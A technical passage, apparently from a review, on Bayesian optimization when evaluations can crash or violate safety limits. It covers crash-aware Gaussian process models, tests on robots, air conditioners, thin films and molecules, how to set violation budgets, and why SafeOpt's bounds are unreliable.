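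p(y, l | g) = [H(c − g) · N(y; g, s²)]^l · [H(g − c)]^(1−l)

where H is 1 for arguments of zero or more and 0 otherwise, and N(y; g, s²) is the normal density of the reading with noise variance s². For a success, the first bracket applies: the reading lies near g, and g can't be above c. For a failure, only the second bracket remains. It rules out every value of g below c and treats all values above c alike, so nobody has to say how bad the crash was.

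Suppose g is the gas temperature relative to some reference, with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the machine shuts down when g reaches c = 5 degrees. Before any run, every setting has a 69% chance of success. The temperature at a nearby setting has a correlation of 0.9 with the temperature in the first run. The table gives the nearby setting's chance of success after each of three possible outcomes of the first run.

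| First run | Predicted mean nearby | Standard deviation | Chance of success nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, accurate reading of −8 | −7.2 | 4.4 | 99.7% |
| Success, accurate reading of +4 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 63% |
| Crash, no reading | 10.3 | 6.4 | 20% |

A classifier would treat the first two rows alike, but in this model, a success just below the threshold makes the nearby setting look slightly riskier than it did before the run.

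The last row needs an approximation. After a crash, the temperature at the failed setting follows a normal distribution with everything below 5 degrees cut off. With several runs, the joint distribution has one such cut for each setting, and no simple formula gives its mean or variance. Marco and colleagues use expectation propagation, which replaces each cut with a normal-shaped factor. The computer removes one factor, restores the true cut, and computes the resulting mean and variance. It then chooses a new factor that gives the same mean and variance, and cycles through the runs until the factors converge.

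The result is a normal distribution for g at the tried settings, with a mean vector m and a covariance matrix S. The prediction at an untried x is also normal:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ m

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − S K⁻¹) k(x)

where k(x) and K contain the prior covariances, as before. The chance of success is then Φ((c − μ(x))/σ(x)), which is the usual feasibility probability with the limit moved from 0 to c.

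At the crashed setting itself, the exact distribution gives no chance of success, but the normal approximation, with a mean of 11.4 and a standard deviation of 5.2, gives a chance of about 11%. The search can therefore return to a setting that has already failed if the expected improvement there is high enough.

### Learning the threshold

The method also estimates the threshold c, which must be above the highest reading from any successful run. Crashes lower the estimate towards that reading, because they are more likely when c is low. In the example, an untried setting has a 31% chance of crashing if c is 5 but only 16% if c is 10. A gamma prior on the gap between c and the highest successful reading keeps the estimate above it. The method picks the c and kernel parameters with the highest joint posterior probability, using an estimate of the probability of the data that expectation propagation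 also provides.

This gives a single estimate of the threshold, and the feasibility probability is calculated as if that estimate were exact. If no successful evaluation has come near the true threshold, the estimate may be much too low and the search too cautious. Noise can make the estimate too high and the search not cautious enough, because one erroneously high reading raises the estimate's lower bound for the rest of the search.

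The optimizer then uses constrained expected improvement with this feasibility probability. Until an evaluation succeeds, it ignores f and queries the setting most likely to succeed. The model of f excludes crashes, so they don't make good settings near the edge of the safe region look inefficient.

### Tests against three penalties

Marco and colleagues compared their method with ordinary expected improvement under three penalty rules, which assigned a crash an upper bound on the cost, the cost of the first query, or the worst cost so far. The last row of the table shows constrained expected improvement, which had the advantage of being given the true threshold and a reading of g even after a failure. The figures are percentages of safe queries, averaged over 100 runs of 100 queries.

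| Method | Michalewicz, 10 variables | Hartmann, 6 variables | Egg crate, 2 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the cost | 53.0 | 64.5 | 70.0 |
| Cost of the first query | 50.5 | 63.5 | 70.4 |
| Worst cost so far | 51.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| Classified regression | 77.9 | 69.4 | 79.4 |
| Constrained expected improvement, fully informed | 92.9 | 48.1 | 75.1 |

The constraint divides the range into equal blocks, half of them safe, so random sampling would be safe about 50% of the time. In ten dimensions, the penalty methods were safe only slightly more often than that. Classified regression was safe in 77.9% of its queries and had lower average regret than the penalty methods in all three tests. On the Hartmann function it was safer by only five percentage points, but with 100 runs that difference is too large to be chance.

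The fully informed method had lower regret on the Michalewicz and egg crate functions, as expected. On the Hartmann function it did worse than classified regression on both regret and safety, despite having more information. Marco and colleagues don't explain this. The Hartmann result suggests that not all the differences in the table come from how well each method handles missing readings.

The learned threshold differed from the true one by about 5% of the range of g. It was slightly too high on average, which Marco and colleagues attribute to the gamma prior.

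### A robot that learns to jump

In one experiment, a real four-legged robot, Solo, learned to jump as high as possible. Higher jumps draw more current, and too much current makes the voltage drop. The control boards then switch to a safe mode, all the motors stop, and the robot lands badly. A failed jump gave no measurement of height or current.

The objective f was minus the maximum height of the robot's body, and g was the sum of the peak currents in its eight motors. The search adjusted four controller gains, two for the knees and two for the hips, starting from one corner of the range. It was not given the limit on how much current the robot could withstand.

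In 50 trials the robot crashed ten times, always in the same corner of the search space, where high gains made the legs respond too strongly. Between trials 12 and 34, high jumps alternated with crashes. The best jump came at trial 26, with settings close to the crash region. After trial 34 the search moved to safer settings, where jumps were generally lower. An operator who set a cautious current limit beforehand might have excluded the best jump.

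Ten repetitions of that jump averaged a height of 0.784 m and a current of 104 A, and none crashed. The best earlier jump on the same robot, after much hand-tuning, reached 0.65 m. Marco and colleagues report a gain of about 34%, measured from the robot's resting height of 0.25 m. Measured from the ground, the gain is 21%.

The learned threshold was 112 A, about 8 A above the current of the best jump. It could help protect the robot in later experiments, but Marco and colleagues had no independent measurement to check it against. The experiment shows that the model works on hardware, but it was a single run with no penalty method for comparison, so the evidence that the model beats penalties comes from the simulations.

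### Controllers that make an air conditioner unstable

Chakrabarty, Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Extremum seeking controller tuning for heat pump optimization using failure-robust Bayesian optimization*, dealt with crashes in a simulated air conditioner, apparently the one from the VABO study. This time the optimizer tuned a controller instead of choosing the valve position and fan speeds directly. The controller constantly makes small changes to these settings, estimates from the response which direction saves power, and moves them that way.

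This controller has twelve parameters to tune, and many combinations make it unstable. Instability would put a real machine into a protective mode, and it makes the simulation return a meaningless cost or none at all. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried more than 30 combinations by hand, and every one was unstable.

One method weights expected improvement with a Gaussian process classifier and fits the cost model to successful runs only. It retrains the classifier once every 100 queries to save computing time. The suggested practice is to make 10 to 20 of those queries where the classifier is most uncertain. These queries are unlikely to find a good controller, but they quickly show where the unstable region begins.

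After 500 queries, the air conditioner tuned by the failure-aware version of Bayesian optimization settled at 300 W, close to the optimum of 285 W. The ordinary version, also given 500 queries, produced a controller that oscillated around 370 W and took 4.4 hours to settle, compared with 1.0 hour for the failure-aware version. Each query took 10 to 15 minutes to simulate, so a run lasted around four days. Chakrabarty and colleagues report one run per method.

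In a smaller test with eight parameters, the failure-aware search had no failures after query 750, whereas ordinary optimization kept failing at a steady rate to the end. A standard version of constrained expected improvement performed nearly as well as the failure-aware search. The air-conditioner test didn't include that version, so the large gain there is over ignoring the failure region, not over other ways of learning it.

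### Thin films that fail to form

Crashes are routine in materials research, where a failed synthesis leaves no sample to measure. In *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022) grew films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic oxide used for electrodes. They maximized the ratio of the film's electrical resistance at room temperature to its resistance at 4 kelvin. This ratio is higher for purer films, but they couldn't measure it when the material didn't form.

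The first experiments compared several remedies on two artificial functions with two variables, with five runs of 100 queries each. The best fixed penalty depended on the function: 0 gave faster early progress on one but did poorly on the other, where −1 was better. Assigning failed evaluations the worst value observed so far gave quick early progress on both. Adding a classifier made the choice of constant less important but often slowed the search.

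The slower search isn't strong evidence against classifiers, because Wakabayashi and colleagues kept the invented values in the model of the objective when they added the classifier, so their search penalized each failure twice. Marco and colleagues fitted the model of the objective only to successful evaluations, as did Chakrabarty and colleagues.

For the real films, Wakabayashi and colleagues assigned each failed run the worst value measured so far. They varied the supply of ruthenium, the temperature and the distance of the ozone nozzle, which gave 400,000 possible combinations, and they could complete a few runs per day. One of the five random starting films failed, so they assigned it 13.1, the lowest ratio among the other four. Within 35 runs, the best ratio rose from 33.4 in the starting films to 80.1, the highest reported for this material when stretched by the crystal beneath it.

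The best film's temperature and nozzle distance were very close to those of the failed starting film, and the main difference was the ruthenium supply. A harsh penalty on the failure might have delayed the discovery, although one real search isn't enough to confirm this. An earlier study by the same group had varied one condition at a time and only within the range where the material was known to form.

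The group's later paper, *Physics-informed acquisition weighting for stoichiometry-constrained Bayesian optimization of oxide thin-film growth* (Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), multiplies expected improvement by a weight based on known growth physics and applies the method to lanthanum aluminate films. This weight can steer the search from the first run, whereas a classifier must be trained on failures before it can help avoid them. However, wrong or incomplete physics could steer the search away from good settings.

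### Molecules that cannot be made

Hickman and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with eleven strategies and 100 runs per test. Some strategies multiply the acquisition function by the classifier's probability of success. Some allow only settings whose probability is above a threshold. Others mix the two scores, giving the probability more weight as the share of failures rises. The multiplying and mixing strategies cap the probability at 50%, because the search can otherwise get trapped in a region where evaluations are certain to succeed but add no new information.

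The next table covers four functions of two continuous variables, with 100 queries per run. Each cell gives the percentage of failed queries, then the average rank for cumulative regret, where 1 is best and 11 is worst.

| Strategy | Branin | De Jong | Styblinski–Tang | Hyper-ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 28%, 9.2 | 45%, 8.2 | 56%, 8.8 | 45%, 8.5 |
| Ignore failures | 83%, 9.1 | 93%, 9.7 | 94%, 9.2 | 63%, 6.6 |
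| Worst value so far | 3%, 6.1 | 8%, 6.9 | 7%, 5.9 | 9%, 7.5 |
| Success probability above 50% | 9%, 4.3 | 50%, 4.1 | 14%, 4.4 | 9%, 5.0 |
| Success probability above 80% | 8%, 3.5 | 16%, 4.9 | 10%, 4.3 | 7%, 5.0 |

Substituting the worst value so far for a crashed evaluation led to the fewest failures on three of the four functions, but its regret was worse than that of the classifier strategies shown. Hickman and colleagues explain that the penalty also affects good settings near the edge of the safe region. In Marco and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the penalty methods failed more often than their model. The two sets of tests differ in many ways, including the number of variables and the shape of the safe region, so a penalty's results on one problem are a poor guide to its results on another.

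In the first of two tests on chemical data, the search had to find a solar-cell material among 1,276 candidate perovskites. Only 111 were stable, and seven of those had the right electronic properties. Random sampling tested 13.6% of the candidates before it found one of the seven. Requiring a success probability above 50% reduced this to 4.1%, and using the worst value so far did about as well, at 4.2%.

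Hickman and colleagues say the classifier avoided about 180 failed experiments compared with ignoring failures. They seem to have applied the lower failure rate to all 1,276 candidates, although the searches stopped much sooner. On average, the classifier strategy tested about 52 candidates and failed on 39, while the search that ignored failures tested about 114 and failed on 99. The reduction is therefore closer to 60 failed experiments, which is still substantial.

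The second test was a search for the most potent cancer drug candidate among 270 molecules. Chemists had tried to make 96 of them and succeeded with 71, and a model filled in the results for the rest. About 21% of the molecules counted as impossible to make. Ignoring failures was among the fastest strategies because the software never proposes the same molecule twice, so it can't keep retrying one that failed.

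One strategy found the best molecule after testing 7.6% of the list, and about seven of its 21 attempts (33%) failed. A more cautious strategy, which required an 80% chance of success, had a failure rate of only 20%. But it had to test 16.2% of the list, about 44 molecules, so it had slightly more failures in total, about nine.

Hickman and colleagues recommend choosing a strategy by how inconvenient a failure is. If a failure is little more inconvenient than an ordinary experiment, they would use the strategy expected to find the best result fastest. They suggest a threshold of about 50% for moderate inconvenience, and about 80% if a failure means repairs or dangerous substances. The drug example shows that a low failure rate can come with a much longer search, so a laboratory that pays for each failure should compare strategies by the expected number of failures before the search succeeds.

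## What tolerated violations gain in escaping a local safe region

Accepting some unsafe queries can help a search reach a better safe region that is cut off from its starting point. It can also help the search find the best setting in its own region sooner, because it uses fewer queries to prove its surroundings safe. Xu and colleagues give both as reasons for VABO. The two gains depend on different conditions, but experiments often don't separate them.

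### Why strict safety cannot cross a gap

Suppose there is one set-point, and the model uses a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 1, a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The values of g at two settings a distance d apart then have correlation r = exp(−d²/2). If the only reading so far is a noise-free g = −1, the model predicts a mean of −r and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) at distance d from that reading.

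| Distance from the reading | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper bound (β = 2) | Chance of being safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.38 | −0.15 | 99% |
| 0.5 | −0.88 | 0.47 | +0.06 | 97% |
| 1 | −0.61 | 0.80 | +0.98 | 78% |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.99 | +1.85 | 55% |
| 3 | −0.01 | 1.00 | +1.99 | 50% |

A strict search with β = 2 allows the setting at 0.4 but not the one at 0.5. In general, a single reading m below the limit certifies settings up to √ln(1 + m²/4) away. This distance is 0.47 for m = 1, 0.25 for m = 0.5 and 0.05 for m = 0.1, so the steps get shorter as the search nears the edge of the safe region.

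Additional readings help a little. A second exact reading of −1, taken at 0.4, extends the certified range from 0.47 to about 1.03. Common modelling choices shorten the range. Stenger and colleagues found that applications of safe Bayesian optimization most often use a rough kernel, the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, and a short length scale. With that kernel, the first step is only 0.32 length scales.

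At distance 3, the reading has almost no influence, so the chance of being safe is just the prior's 50%. In theory, enough exact readings on the near side would determine g on the far side too, because g is so smooth under this kernel, but even slight measurement noise makes that impractical.

The version of SafeOpt that uses a Lipschitz constant L can't cross an unsafe gap between safe regions. If a setting is m below the limit, the algorithm certifies only settings within m/L of it. If L is correct, everything within that distance is safe, so each step stays inside the same connected region. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces L with the norm of g and a distance based on the kernel, but its optimality guarantee still covers only the settings reachable by such steps.

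### What one risky query achieves

A single query at distance 3 reaches the far side. If it returns −1, strict expansion can continue from there, starting with the settings within 0.47. If it returns +1, the search has made one violation, and the result shows with the same confidence that the settings within 0.47 are unsafe.

Tolerant methods differ in whether they permit this query:

| Method | Condition for a query at distance 3 |
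|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | Never permitted, since the upper bound is +1.99 |
| VABO, ε = 0.01 | The remaining budget must cover an excess of 2.3 |
| SAFE-BOCP | β must be almost zero, so its running excess must be near zero or below |
| XsF | Permitted during risky search |
| CONFIG, β = 3 | Always permitted, since the lower bound is −3.01 |
| Constrained expected improvement | Permitted, but the score is halved |

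VABO's condition is hard to meet. If the prior standard deviation of the gas temperature is 10 degrees, an excess of 2.3 standard deviations is 23 degrees, or more than 500 squared degrees under the quadratic violation cost. A budget that covers an excess of one standard deviation lengthens the first step from 0.41 to 0.86 length scales, which may be enough to cross a narrow gap. Anyone using VABO to escape a local safe region therefore has to check that the budget allows a long enough jump.

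### Tests with separate safe regions

The clearest comparison comes from the simulations that Marco and colleagues used to test their crash model. The constraint divides the range into a checkerboard of safe and unsafe blocks. With two variables, the board has four squares, and the two safe ones touch only at a corner. With six variables it has 64 blocks, and with ten it has 1,024. Every run started at a random safe setting and made 100 queries.

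With two variables, SafeOpt made no unsafe queries in 100 runs, but it never left the region where it started. Marco and colleagues couldn't run it with six or ten variables because it scales poorly.

Marco and colleagues also tested PIBU, which learns the boundary from success and failure labels and expands the safe area around the starting point. PIBU was safe in 96%, 81% and 86% of its queries with two, six and ten variables, compared with 79%, 69% and 78% for the crash model. However, PIBU had worse regret with two and six variables, which they explain by its local search missing better safe areas elsewhere. The crash model found better settings in those two cases, but made about 17 more unsafe queries per run with two variables and about 11 more with six. With ten variables, it made about eight more, and the two methods had similar regret.

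The checkerboard suits methods that jump, because half of the range is safe and a random jump therefore succeeds half the time. A model with a prior mean of zero and a limit of zero assigns the same prior probability of success. But CONFIG also escaped its starting region in the test with six parallel strips, where less than a third of the range was safe.

A hardware test in *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gives a better idea of how many failures an escape can involve. The test tuned two gains of a controller that balances a pole on a rotating arm, and the safe settings formed at least two separate regions. SafeOpt stayed in the first. Constrained expected improvement found a controller about as good as the best one in the second region after 28 queries in one run and 18 in another, but those runs had 10 and 7 failures. GoSafe, a strict method that can interrupt a trial, also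 reached the second region without any failures, but it needed far more trials.

The benefit was small here because the best controller in the second region was only slightly better than the best in the first. The speed comparison is also uneven, because Baumann and colleagues gave constrained expected improvement a length scale ten times as long as GoSafe's so that it would explore faster. Still, the experiment shows that separate safe regions occur on real machines and that a tolerant search can find them in a few dozen trials.

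### Faster progress within one region

A strict search can also be slow when no unsafe region blocks its path. To reach a promising setting two length scales away, it has to make several queries in between, and SafeOpt may use others to expand in directions that turn out to be useless. A tolerant search can try the promising setting at once, without any violations if the whole area is safe.

In *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020) tuned the controller of a grinding-machine axis in simulation. After 50 iterations, SafeOpt still had a higher cost than constrained expected improvement. With tuned model parameters, it also had more violations, because it samples near the boundary to expand its safe set.

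Such violations are not unusual for SafeOpt in practice. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) showed in numerical experiments that the usual shortcuts for setting SafeOpt's bounds can cause them. The alternative to a method that openly permits violations is therefore often one that makes some by accident. In the vapour-compression study, for example, the SafeOpt version also had a small violation cost, and VABO's power savings over it could reflect either kind of gain.

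An experiment on phone antennas gives a rough idea of how much strict safety slows the search. Castell Blasco and Bouton simulated 15 networks and tuned one antenna setting at a time, with 60 queries per run. Random search over the whole range, ignoring safety, approached the best value faster than either of their two safe methods. The comparison favors random search, because 60 random queries cover a single setting's range quite densely and the best value found may come from an unsafe setting.

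A strict search may make no progress when there are many variables, as happened with SafeOpt in the 1,000-variable test by Wei and colleagues. All the tolerant methods completed their runs, and between 77% and 81% of their queries were safe.

Wei and colleagues then used their optimistic method, HDSafeBO, to adjust an electrode array implanted in a paraplegic patient's spinal cord so that it would activate chosen leg muscles without activating others. They started from 132 configurations based on clinical knowledge and made 504 further trials over a month. Selectivity improved for seven of the eight target muscles. Three of the configurations HDSafeBO suggested were unsafe and caused large leg movements, but no pain or physical damage. The experiment shows that tolerating violations can do little harm, but Wei and colleagues did not run a strict method on the patient, so we don't know what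 one would have achieved.

### When tolerance gains nothing

If the safe settings form one connected region and the strict search can cover it in the time available, tolerating violations may gain nothing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly*. Their task was to push and pull the edge of an aircraft fuselage section until it matched the next section, without damaging the composite material. They compared a strict method with BO-ACL, which deliberately queries uncertain settings near the boundary to locate it.

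The first test function has two variables, and a setting is safe if x₂ ≥ x₁², so the safe region has no gaps. Over five runs, the strict method had no violations and an average simple regret of 0.057. BO-ACL violated the constraint in 31.5% of its queries and had an average regret of 0.070. The regrets varied so much between runs that this difference means little, but there is no sign that the violations helped.

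The result was clearer on the simulated fuselage. With eight actuators, the strict method again had no violations, and it left a smaller average gap than BO-ACL at both noise levels. At the lower noise level, the gaps were 0.032 inches for the strict method and 0.046 inches for BO-ACL, even though 56% of the force settings BO-ACL tried were unsafe in the runs where Liu and colleagues counted violations. At the higher noise level, the gaps were 0.046 and 0.058 inches, and 65% of BO-ACL's settings were unsafe.

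This is good evidence that violations aren't useful in themselves. It is weaker evidence against tolerance in general, because BO-ACL spends many of its queries on learning the boundary. Liu and colleagues did not test constrained expected improvement or a method with a violation budget, which both choose queries mainly for their expected performance.

An optimum close to the seed has the same effect, as in the two test problems where SafeOpt beat CONFIG.

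Jumping also fails when safe regions are rare. If a share p of the range is safe and the search jumps at random, it makes (1 − p)/p violations on average before it lands on a safe setting. That is one violation if half the range is safe and 49 if 2% is. The search can do better than random by avoiding settings near earlier violations, but this helps less as the number of variables grows. Suppose each query shows whether the settings within 0.47 length scales of it are safe, and the range is ten length scales wide in each variable. Covering the range then takes at least 11 queries with one variable, 143 with two, and 17 million with six.

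The 1,000-variable test avoided this problem because so much of the range was safe. Wei and colleagues argue that this is common in practice, since prior knowledge of a system usually limits the search to a reasonable range. They warn that their method may make more unsafe decisions on a completely unexplored problem.

Finally, the model may be wrong about the far side. A model with a prior mean of zero gives every distant setting a 50% chance of being safe, whether the true share is 90% or 2%. If the true share is 2%, the search keeps making jumps that nearly always fail, despite their predicted 50% chance of being safe. A pessimistic prior mean of +2 causes the opposite mistake. It gives distant settings only a 2% chance of being safe, so constrained expected improvement cuts their scores by 98% and may never try a good region there. If the length scale is three times too long, one violation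 rules out an area three times as wide as it should, and that area may contain a good region.

### Crossing a gap without paying in violations

The simplest alternative is to start from several seeds, or known safe settings. SafeOpt's safe set doesn't have to be connected, so one seed in each safe region is enough for it to explore them all. Finding those seeds is difficult, but a simulator can help. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, note that a simulation model is usually too inaccurate to find the best controller but may be good enough to supply a safe one. Their example is a robot arm, for which a controller that barely moves the arm would be a safe start. A seed found this way helps with gaps between safe regions only if it lies in a different region from the other seeds, and it may be unsafe if the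 simulator puts the safety boundary in the wrong place.

GoSafe crosses gaps by interrupting dangerous trials. It works in three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt from the seed until it finds nothing more to explore.
2. Start safe trials from different states of the machine, such as different pole angles, to learn from which states a known controller can recover.
3. Try untested settings anywhere in the range. If the machine approaches the edge of the recoverable states, switch to a known controller that can recover from there.

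If a trial in the third stage succeeds, the search returns to the first stage and explores the new region. In the pole-balancing experiment, GoSafe made 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second before it began looking for new regions. It had to interrupt most of the trials in the third stage, but the pole did not fall in any run.

This requires a trial that somebody can stop in time, so it cannot be used for a drug that has already been given or a batch that has already reacted. The cooling machine would qualify only if its gas temperature rose slowly enough for a return to the factory set-points to keep it below the limit. The safety proof also relies on a known norm bound, as SafeOpt's does. GoSafe can also miss the best setting. If the best controller briefly takes the machine outside the recoverable states, GoSafe interrupts it every time and never measures how well it performs.

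Data from similar systems can also reveal distant safe regions. Castell Blasco and Bouton initialized one antenna's model with ten results from the most similar other antenna. In one example, this opened three separate safe regions at once. On average, the search found the best tilt about seven queries earlier than SafeOpt, which would save about a week in a network where each query takes a day.

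This works only if the systems are very similar. In the unit-variance example, suppose another machine gives an exact reading of −1 at a distant setting, and g on the two machines has a correlation of ρ. The formula is the same as for distance, so a strict rule with β = 2 admits the setting only if ρ is at least 0.89. With a reading of −2, 0.71 is enough. With a correlation of 0.39, the average for the least similar antennas when Castell Blasco and Bouton tuned beam width, the reading would have to be 4.7 prior standard deviations below the limit. This fits their finding that data from poorly matched antennas brought no improvement. The data didn't slow the search either, because their model gives less weight to data from less similar antennas.

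Borrowed data can also make an unsafe setting look safe. If the two systems differ at the setting chosen from that data, the first query there may be a violation, and the search has no nearby measurements from its own system to indicate the risk.

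## When accepting unsafe evaluations is reasonable

Marco and colleagues contrast their drill, where a few broken bits are acceptable in exchange for faster drilling, with a self-driving car, where a bad decision may kill someone and tuning must avoid all failures. Most machines lie between these extremes, and whether to accept unsafe evaluations depends on five conditions.

### Five conditions for tolerance

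The harm should be small and reversible. Replacing a broken drill bit, for example, takes a new bit and some working time. For the compressor that Xu and colleagues studied, only small, brief violations meet this condition. Even small violations add some permanent wear, so it makes sense to limit their total harm as well.

Accepting unsafe evaluations is more reasonable when someone can stop a trial that goes wrong. An operator can halt a real cart-pole with an emergency stop, but nobody can take back a dose of a drug once it has been given.

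The operator must also be able to measure violations, or at least count them, to know when the budget has run out. A thermometer measures how far the compressor exceeded its temperature limit, but not how much wear this caused. A search can therefore stay within its budget and still shorten the machine's life if the assumed link between temperature and wear is wrong.

The people who bear the harm from unsafe evaluations should have agreed to it beforehand. Customers who sign up for the cloud service described by Zhou and Ji, which may finish up to 5% of jobs late, can expect an occasional delay. But the service would also meet the 5% limit if one in twenty customers got every result late, which those customers probably didn't agree to. People who share the road with a self-driving car haven't agreed to take part in tuning it.

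Finally, the gain should last longer than the search. Better drill settings can make up for ten broken bits many times over if the drill will make 100,000 more holes, but probably can't if it is hired for one afternoon.

### Comparing the gain with the cost of failures

The last condition leads to a simple calculation. Let G be the expected gain per use, N the number of uses, F the expected number of failures and C the cost of each. Tolerating failures pays on average if

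G · N > F · C

Both G and F should be differences from what a strict search would achieve, since a strict search usually improves the machine too.

Suppose a tolerant search is expected to save 50 cents more per hole than a strict one, and a broken bit costs $200 including lost time. The gain is $50,000 over 100,000 holes, while ten broken bits cost $2,000. If the drill makes only 2,000 more holes, the gain is $1,000 and the strict search is better.

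The trade-off is much closer for the cooling machine. In the repeated version of that study, raising the violation budget from 0 to 10 squared degrees lowered average power by 4.6 W, a difference that could be due to chance. Over 20,000 hours of operation, that would save 92 kWh, or about $18 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a new compressor costs $1,000, an added 2% chance of destroying it would cancel the saving. VABO's 9% power saving in the original preprint doesn't apply to this decision because it is measured against the starting set-points, not a strict search.

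Accepting unsafe evaluations becomes reasonable if the same set-points suit 1,000 identical machines, because the saving is then about $18,000 and only the test machine is damaged.

### When a failure can end everything

The calculation so far treats every failure as a separate bill. Now suppose that each broken bit also has a 1% chance of wrecking the drill, which is worth $300,000. The chance that the drill survives n failures is

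(1 − q)ⁿ, with q = 0.01

The probability that the drill survives ten failures is 0.904, so there is almost a one in ten chance of losing it. The search is still profitable on average. The expected gain falls to about $45,200, and subtracting $2,000 for the bits and an expected loss of about $28,700 from wrecking the drill leaves about $14,500.

A company that tunes hundreds of drills separately could accept these odds, because its losses would average out. A company with one drill couldn't rely on the average, because a single loss might bankrupt it. Most people would reject a 10% risk of someone dying, whatever the gain.

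The owner can deal with this by choosing the largest acceptable chance of ruin, r, before the search. The number of failures must then satisfy

n ≤ ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − q)

which is roughly r/q when both are small. If r is 1%, the budget is one failure when q is 1%, ten when q is 0.1%, and 100 when q is 0.01%.

### Deriving a budget from the harm

These figures set two upper limits on a failure budget, which should be no higher than the lower one. The first is the largest number of failures that keeps the chance of ruin acceptable. The second is the point at which one more permitted failure would add less to the expected gain than it costs, including its share of the risk of ruin. Simulations can help find the second limit by showing how the final setting improves as the budget grows. On the cooling machine, for example, raising the budget from 10 to 20 failures saved another 2.8 W on average,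 worth about $11 under the same assumptions.

If violations differ in size, the same reasoning applies to their total cost, provided that the cost function reflects actual damage. For example, if each squared degree of excess causes about $2 of wear, a budget of 10 squared degrees allows about $20 of wear.

Published budgets seldom come from such a calculation. Marco and colleagues did not derive their budgets of 5 to 15 failures from the cost of a failure. Xu and colleagues preferred a budget of 10 because a larger one hardly sped up the search, not because of any limit on what the compressors could tolerate. Such choices are fine for comparing algorithms, but an operator shouldn't copy them.

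A budget that is too large does harm, because an optimizer does not penalize failures within the budget. If the budget is ten when three would have been enough, XsF may break several more bits towards the end of a run for very little gain.

A limit on violations can also be too strict for a method to guarantee with few evaluations. Avery and colleagues describe a blood-pressure trial in which up to 1% of treatments are allowed to violate a safety constraint. With a step size of 2 and a starting excess of zero, the rate guarantee they build on requires more than 150 patients at this limit. If the bound on the standard treatment's outcome has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the adjusted limit is lower and the trial needs about 300 patients.

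### The case for strictness

The least reliable number in these calculations is q. An engineer who doesn't know which settings overheat a machine is unlikely to know how often overheating destroys it. Showing by experiment, with 95% confidence, that q is below 1% would take about 300 failures without a disaster. The violations that matter most may also happen at settings nobody has experience with.

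A strict rule doesn't require the user to choose q or put a number on the harm. It also doesn't impose a risk on people who never agreed to take one. Fiedler and colleagues defend strict methods for cases where a controller could damage a plant, a robot could destroy itself, or a treatment could hurt a patient. They point out that in these cases safety has to hold from the first query. The user can't use a few trials to find out how cautious the algorithm should be.

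This is a convincing argument for strict safety as a goal, but a weaker one for using SafeOpt, because SafeOpt achieves that goal only if its settings are right.

### How often strict methods violate the constraint

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often the usual bounds, μ ± 2σ, fail when the settings are wrong. They generated 100 random functions of one variable with a known norm of 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy readings and computed the bounds from each dataset. On average, the true function left the bounds somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, so the bounds were much less reliable for some functions than for others.

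They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 queries per run. As in the original SafeOpt, they maximized f and required it to stay above a threshold. The published version gives these results, where performance is the share of the distance from the safety threshold to the best possible value:

| Method and setting | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that could not start | Final performance |
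|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With the common choice of β = 2, SafeOpt violated the constraint in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. With a norm bound of 2.5, it did so in 1,338 runs, although the user had asked for a failure probability of at most 1%. The averages over all functions are far lower, but they don't help an engineer tuning a single machine, and the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function.

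The correct norm bound prevented all violations, but almost a third of the runs could not start because the confidence bounds were so wide that SafeOpt couldn't certify any new setting. Doubling the norm bound for extra safety raised this share to two thirds. A user who doesn't know the norm therefore can't simply choose a very large norm bound.

The model's length scale matters too. In another test with a rougher kernel, Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the correct norm but a length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, since the worst function can't have a lower rate than the average. Both are far above 1%.

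Fiedler and colleagues therefore regard SafeOpt with a constant such as β = 2 as cautious rather than strictly safe optimization. This weakens the practical case against methods with an explicit violation budget, but it does not make violations acceptable on a dangerous machine. For such a machine, it is better to find a strict method whose assumptions the engineer can check.

### Safety from a limit on the slope

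Fiedler and colleagues propose such a method, called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization). It judges safety by the Lipschitz constant L, which limits the slope of g, and the largest possible measurement error E. After a reading y at a setting x, it admits every setting x′ for which

y + E + L · d(x, x′) ≤ 0

where d is the distance between the two settings. The proof takes one line. The true g(x) is at most y + E, and g can rise by at most L · d on the way to x′, so g(x′) can't be above zero. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty and not just with high probability.

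Suppose the cooling machine runs 8 degrees under its limit, the thermometer is accurate to within 1 degree, and the temperature changes by at most 0.5 degrees per step of the expansion valve. LoSBO then admits all valve positions up to 14 steps away.

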